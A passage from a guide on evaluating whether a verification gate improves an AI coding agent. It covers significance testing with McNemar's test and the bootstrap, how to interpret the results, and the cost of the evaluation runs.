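A gain is harder to confirm on a strong model, because the model fails few tasks that the check could fix. Even five tasks fixed and none broken is not significant (*p* = 0.06), so the team needs at least six fixed. A model that already solves 97% of the tasks fails only about six in 200, and the check would have to fix all six. The same money is better spent on harder tasks, which the new model fails perhaps a third of the time.

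Running each task several times reduces the noise, but runs of the same task tend to come out alike, so the team can't count the extra runs as new tasks in McNemar's test. It can instead average the runs for each task and use a bootstrap, as Vats and Golev did for their intervals. A program draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

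### Acting on the result

| Result with the new model | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no unverified actions with the check off | The model already does what the check enforces | Remove the instruction or review. A gate costs little to keep |
| The check prevents unverified actions, but no more tasks pass | The tests don't cover the damage, or there is little damage | Keep it for actions that are hard to undo |

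| The check breaks as many tasks as it fixes | It disturbs correct work | Read the broken runs, then remove or narrow the check |

The team should read the runs behind the broken tasks even when the check fixes more tasks than it breaks. Among nine broken tasks, a few may fail for the same reason, such as a gate that requires a reproduction for changes that don't fix a bug. Adding one exception to the gate's condition could recover them.

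At the costs in the invented example, the two arms of 300 runs cost $459. A team that uses the agent for a few thousand tasks a month can afford that whenever it changes the model or the effort setting. A smaller team can run 50 tasks with the check off and count only the unverified actions. This costs $37 and shows whether the agent still takes actions that the check would prevent.
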